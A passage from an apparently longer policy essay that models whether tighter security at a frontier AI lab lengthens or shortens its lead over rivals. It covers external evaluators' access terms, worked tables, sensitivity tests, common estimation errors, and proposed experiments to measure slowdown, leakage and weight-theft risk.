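Apollo's terms with OpenAI are meant to protect secrets without letting OpenAI suppress unfavourable findings. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI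 refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics consider the evaluators' access too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that they would have "employee-like access". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad the programme exists but judged that it falls short of Altman's promise.

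The security case for limiting evaluators' access depends on how the lab is organized. In the earlier example, 200 people each have a 1% chance of being a spy. If all of them know everything, adding six evaluators with the same risk raises the expected share of secrets lost from 86.6% to 87.4%. If the lab has ten compartments and the evaluators can see into all of them, the loss rises from 18% to 23%. Confining the six to one compartment keeps the loss below 19%. Evaluators therefore add almost nothing to the risk at a lab with loose security, and such a lab can't credibly refuse them on those grounds. A lab with strict compartments has a better reason to limit access, but its employees are also the least able to notice one another's mistakes.

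### Enter these effects in the calculation

Other labs lower p, the preventable share of the leakage loss. In the three-lab example, a lab that tightens alone prevents only a quarter of the loss it would expect to prevent if it considered only its own leaks, and labs that tighten together prevent about 72% of it. If those corrections held for every route, the preventable share for the mixed package would fall from 26% to 6.5% for a lab acting alone and 19% for labs acting together. With a leakage loss of 5 months, the package would save 0.3 months in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The correction doesn't apply to methods and weights that only the leader has. The lab should calculate its lead over domestic competitors separately, because the whole delay counts toward that lead if it acts alone.

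Safety research needs its own entry, because a lab can have a longer lead and still complete less safety work, so subtracting lost safety work from the lead would be misleading. For each package, the lab should estimate how long its lead would last and how much safety work it could complete in that time, and reject any package that allows too little safety work.

Outside scrutiny is best treated as a limit on which measures are acceptable. The value of an evaluator's warning is hard to estimate in months of lead, and a lab under pressure will be tempted to put it at zero. The lab could instead rule out, in advance, any measure that would keep evaluators from examining the evidence for its main safety claims or from saying publicly what they weren't allowed to see. It would then choose the best remaining package of measures. If the best package overall would add 0.8 months of lead and the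 best acceptable one 0.6, the lab would give up 0.2 months to preserve scrutiny, and its leaders can decide openly whether to accept that loss.

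## Run the calculation and test how fragile the answer is

Secrecy changes the lead by the months it saves, minus the part of the leader's delay that the rival doesn't share:

change in lead = pK − (1 − f)·T·s/(1 − s)

The table below shows three cases with illustrative inputs. All three use a follower share of 0.3, which is between the 0.17 that matches the working estimate of leaks and the 0.5 that follows from the AI Futures Project's guesses.

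| | Light measures now | Heavy measures now | Heavy measures in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining research time (T) | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Leakage loss (K) | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| Preventable share (p) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slowdown (s) | 3% | 25% | 25% |
| Lead saved | 1.5 months | 3.0 months | 2.5 months |
| Delay to the leader | 0.7 months | 8.0 months | 2.0 months |
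| Lead lost to the delay | 0.5 months | 5.6 months | 1.4 months |
| Change in lead | +1.0 month | −2.6 months | +1.1 months |
| Break-even slowdown | 8% | 15% | 37% |

### Light measures now

A leakage loss of 6 months is slightly above the working estimate of 5. A 3% slowdown is near the bottom of the range for light measures, so it suits a lab that already has some of them in place. A preventable share of 25% is generous, because light measures alone would stop only about 16% of the loss. A lab could reach that share by also monitoring its customers well enough to stop some distillation.

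The gain stays positive under most single changes to the assumptions. It falls to 0.4 months if the lab doesn't monitor its customers, and to 0.8 if the rival shares none of the delay. It disappears if the slowdown exceeds 8% or the leakage loss is below about 2 months.

Several slightly worse inputs can also remove the gain. The working values for light measures are a 5% slowdown, a preventable share of 16% and a leakage loss of 5 months. With these values, the lab saves 0.8 months and loses 0.9. Light measures therefore shorten the lead very little, if at all, but they aren't certain to lengthen it.

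### Heavy measures now

The lab loses 2.6 months of lead even with these inputs, which favour secrecy. The slowdown is a little below the working value of 27%, and the preventable share is well above the 37% estimated for heavy measures. Secrecy would break even only if the slowdown were kept to 15%, almost the bottom of the range, or if the leakage loss were more than 11 months.

A leakage loss that large corresponds to a follower share of about 0.5. If leaks would erase 12 months of lead, heavy measures save 6 months and lose 4, for a net gain of 2. So two people who agree about everything inside the lab can disagree about whether to adopt heavy measures because they disagree about how much Chinese labs copy.

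The 3 months saved in this case are close to a result from Gan only by coincidence, so they don't independently confirm it. In Gan's model, halving the spread of methods to the follower adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs to catch a leader that has halted. That figure doesn't measure the lead at a milestone, and it leaves out how much security slows the leader.

### Heavy measures in the last six months

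Here the lab applies the same rules for a quarter of the time, so the delay falls from 8 months to 2. The leakage loss falls only from 6 months to 5, which is the sum of two expected losses. With a follower share of 0.3, continuing leaks would erase 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 months, and a 40% chance of a theft that takes 8 months of lead would add 3.2. If heavy measures stop 80% of the loss from theft, they save 2.6 months, about half of the total, even if they stop no other leaks. A preventable share of 0.5 is therefore reasonable.

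However, 40% is the high estimate for theft. The working estimate of the leakage loss with six months to go was only 2 or 3 months, and these measures break even at 2.8 months. The case for them therefore depends on whether the lab expects a serious attempt to steal its weights.

The follower share may also be too high this close to the milestone. If the rival shares none of the delay, the gain falls to half a month. All of this assumes that the lab built the facilities and vetted the staff beforehand.

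### Compare packages by their extra months

Suppose the lab can also choose a medium package, which slows research by 10% and stops 40% of the leakage loss. With 24 months to go, it saves 2.4 months and loses 1.9, so it gains half a month, compared with one month for light measures.

The table shows what each step up adds, with the same inputs as the three cases.

| Step | Extra months saved, 24 months to go | Extra months lost, 24 months to go | Extra months saved, 6 months to go | Extra months lost, 6 months to go |
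|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures to light | 1.50 | 0.52 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Light to medium | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Medium to heavy | 0.60 | 3.73 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

With 24 months to go, the lab should stop at light measures. With six months left, it should move to the medium package, which gains 1.5 months in total. Heavy measures gain 1.1 months, about the same as light ones, so lighter measures provide most of their apparent benefit with much smaller drawbacks. If the leakage loss stays at 5 months, moving from medium to heavy measures isn't worthwhile until about three months remain.

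A developer that must keep its lead might still move from medium to heavy measures earlier. If medium measures stop 60% of thefts and heavy ones stop 80%, a 40% chance of theft falls to 16% with medium measures and 8% with heavy ones. The developer would give up almost a month of lead to halve the remaining risk.

The same comparison works for single rules. A lab might find that banning personal devices saves more lead than it loses, while requiring two approvals for every request does the opposite. If the lab tests only the whole package, it can miss several bad rules because the gains from a few good ones offset their losses.

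### Changes that reverse the answer

The medium package is a useful test of fragility because its gain is small. The next table changes one input at a time from a baseline of 24 months to go, a leakage loss of 6 months, a preventable share of 0.4, a follower share of 0.3 and a slowdown of 10%.

| Input changed | New value | Change in lead | Value at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.5 months | |
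| Slowdown (s) | 25% | −3.2 months | 12.5% |
| Preventable share (p) | 0.2 | −0.7 months | 0.31 |
| Leakage loss (K) | 3 months | −0.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Remaining research time (T) | 36 months | −0.4 months | 31 months |
| Follower share (f) | 0 | −0.3 months | 0.1 |

All of these new values are plausible, and the starting values aren't especially cautious. The mixed package, the closest match among the earlier estimates, had a 12% slowdown and a 26% preventable share. With those figures and a leakage loss of 5 months, the lab loses a full month of lead.

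Small errors can reverse the answer if they all favor secrecy. If the true slowdown is 11%, the preventable share is 0.36 and the leakage loss is 5.4 months, secrecy shortens the lab's lead by 0.1 months. Each of those inputs is only a tenth less favorable to secrecy than the lab assumed, and nobody can currently estimate any of them that precisely.

Other labs' behavior matters at least as much. If the lab tightens secrecy alone and its preventable share falls to a quarter as a result, the medium package loses 1.3 months of lead, and light measures lose about 0.1 months instead of gaining 1.0.

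Two rows of the table should be read with caution because the inputs aren't independent. The result for a longer project holds the leakage loss at 6 months. If the loss instead grows in proportion to the time remaining, it reaches 9 months over a 36-month project, and the package gains 0.8 months instead of losing 0.4.

The follower share and the leakage loss also have to change together, as they do in the next table, because continuing leaks erase f × 24 months. The working estimate for theft adds 0.9 months to that loss.

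| Follower share (f) | Matching leakage loss (K) | Change in lead from the medium package |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 months | −1.1 months |
| 0.2 | 5.7 months | +0.1 months |
| 0.3 | 8.1 months | +1.4 months |
| 0.5 | 12.9 months | +3.8 months |

Changing the follower share alone, from 0.3 to 0, moved the result by 0.8 months. When the leakage loss moves with it, the results in this table differ by almost five. The rival's dependence on the leader is therefore much more important than a one-at-a-time test suggests. (By this reckoning, a leakage loss of 6 months goes with a follower share of about 0.21, which would reduce the medium package's gain from 0.5 months to 0.3.)

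### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat the whole observed lead as at risk. Epoch AI has measured gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If a lab used that gap as its leakage loss, the medium package would appear to lose 0.3 months with a four-month gap and gain 3.7 months with a 14-month gap, even if the amount leaking never changed.

If the estimate of K changes with each new benchmark, the answer may be fragile. Benchmarks disagree even on whether the gap is growing. The Decoder pointed out that the US government's test showed Chinese models falling further behind, while independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap.

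Much of the gap comes from chips, which a leak cannot transfer. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Another error is to count independent discovery as leakage. A lab is probably making this error if its list of leaked methods is just a list of methods that both it and its rival use. Such a list would include reasoning models, although the labs that followed OpenAI could have worked from public information. For each method, the lab should estimate when the rival would have had it without a leak. If these estimates halve a 6-month leakage loss, the medium package goes from gaining 0.5 months to losing 0.7.

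Buck Shlegeris would probably remove more than half, because he doubts that AI companies have many important secrets. Open models are fairly close behind despite having less computing power and worse data. That is a reasonable argument for a low K, but only the history of particular methods can show whether leaks keep the open models close.

A lab can also overstate the preventable share by forgetting distillation. Suppose compartments and clearances would stop 40% of the leaks that pass through the lab's own staff and systems. If distillation causes 30% of the total loss, these measures stop only 28% of the total, and the medium package loses 0.2 months. Rules about staff could then prevent at most 70% of the loss, so a higher estimate is a clear sign of this error.

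Some calculations apply a slowdown for longer than the measures last. If the lab in the third case applied the slowdown from its six months of heavy measures to all 24 months of remaining research, it would calculate a loss of 3.1 months instead of a gain of 1.1. This error is easy to spot because temporary measures appear to delay the milestone as much as permanent ones. The opposite mistake is to count the slowdown only from the day the rules take effect, when researchers may already have lost time to vetting and moving offices.

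The hardest error to notice is counting the same copying in both f and K. The follower share already accounts for a slower leader having less to leak. If a lab compares leaks per month before and after it tightens security, it will count that reduction again by crediting it to security.

For example, suppose the measures stop 40% of leaks and slow research by 10%. Leaks per month fall by 46%, because 0.6 × 0.9 is 0.54. If the lab enters 0.46 instead of 0.40 as the preventable share, the medium package seems to gain 0.9 months instead of 0.5. The lab can recognize this error because the preventable share rises whenever the slowdown does, and can avoid it by counting leaks per research result instead of per month.

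### What to measure first

The most useful quantity to measure depends on how heavy the secrecy measures are. Over 24 months, heavy measures would lose the lab 2.7 to 15.5 months of lead if they slowed it by 14% to 48%, and would save 1 to 5 months if leakage losses were 2 to 10 months. The range is wider for the slowdown, so a lab considering heavy measures should measure that first. Light measures could lose 0.3 to 1.9 months through slowdown and save 0.5 to 2.5. These ranges are similarly wide, so both effects are worth measuring.

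The slowdown is also the easiest input to test, because a lab can put some teams into compartments and leave others as they are. The closest thing to such a trial comes from outside AI labs. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compared periods when participants could see the best solution so far with periods when they couldn't. The open periods produced about 2.3 times as many new records.

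If the number of records measured research speed, hiding the best solution would have slowed progress by 57%. That figure is too pessimistic for a lab, because openness mainly increased the number of small improvements, so counting records overstates how much more progress the participants made. A compartment also hides results from only some colleagues. The result is still a good reason to run a trial that measures the size of each improvement as well as the number.

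A lab could choose 20 similar teams, randomly assign ten of them to the stricter rules for three months, then swap the groups. It would record how many experiments each team finished, how long people waited for approval, and how often two teams ran the same experiment. If the restricted teams did a tenth of the lab's research and slowed down by 25%, each three-month period would delay the lab by about two days.

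Twenty teams would give only a rough answer. If a team's output typically varies by 20% from one quarter to the next, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The trial could then distinguish a 25% slowdown from a 3% one, but not a 10% slowdown from a 3% one. Comparing each team's output before and after the swap would help, as would measuring waiting time directly. The lab should also write down its break-even slowdown before the trial begins, so that nobody can adjust the other inputs afterwards to justify a package they favour.

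Each lab has to estimate its own leakage loss, because a trial won't reveal it and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't quantify the impact of losing particular insights. A lab could start with its ten most valuable methods from the past three years. For each one, a small team would record when the lab found it, when the first public hint appeared and when a rival first used it. This might take a few weeks and would show whether methods usually reach rivals before or after the lab reveals them.

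The lab could estimate how quickly a rival would find one of its unpublished methods alone by asking new employees to reconstruct it from public information while they wait for clearance. If they succeed in two months, the secret was never worth much, but failure is less informative because a rival may have more people and more chips.

To estimate the preventable share, the lab can begin by counting the people with access. Dean suggests counting anyone who can see more than 10% of the most useful 20 kilobytes of information from the past 30 days. A lab that ranks its findings each month could get this number from its access records and estimate how much proposed compartments would reduce it.

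The lab could also plant "canary traps", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among the ISL4 measures. It puts a different false detail in each copy of a document, so a detail that turns up elsewhere identifies the copy that leaked. The details have to be harmless, such as an invented project name, or they will mislead the lab's own researchers. Finding none is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, since a rival has no reason to reveal what it knows.

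Distillation needs a separate experiment, in which the lab could train two small models with the same amount of computing power, one on the outputs of its best model and the other on material that a rival could get without them. It should test both on a wide range of tasks, because a lab that tested only mathematics would greatly overestimate its leakage loss. When Epoch AI examined models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the apparent saving in computing power was several-fold on a set of hard science questions but at least a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems.

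The chance of a weight theft is harder to measure, although it matters most in the final months. A lab can estimate how often an attempt would succeed by hiring a skilled team to attack its systems and recording how often the team reaches the weights. It then has to multiply that rate by the chance that a state makes an attempt. If 80% of attempts succeed and the lab puts the chance of an attempt at 50%, the chance of theft is 40%. Defences that cut the success rate to 20% would reduce the chance of theft to 10%, unless the attacker responds by trying more often.
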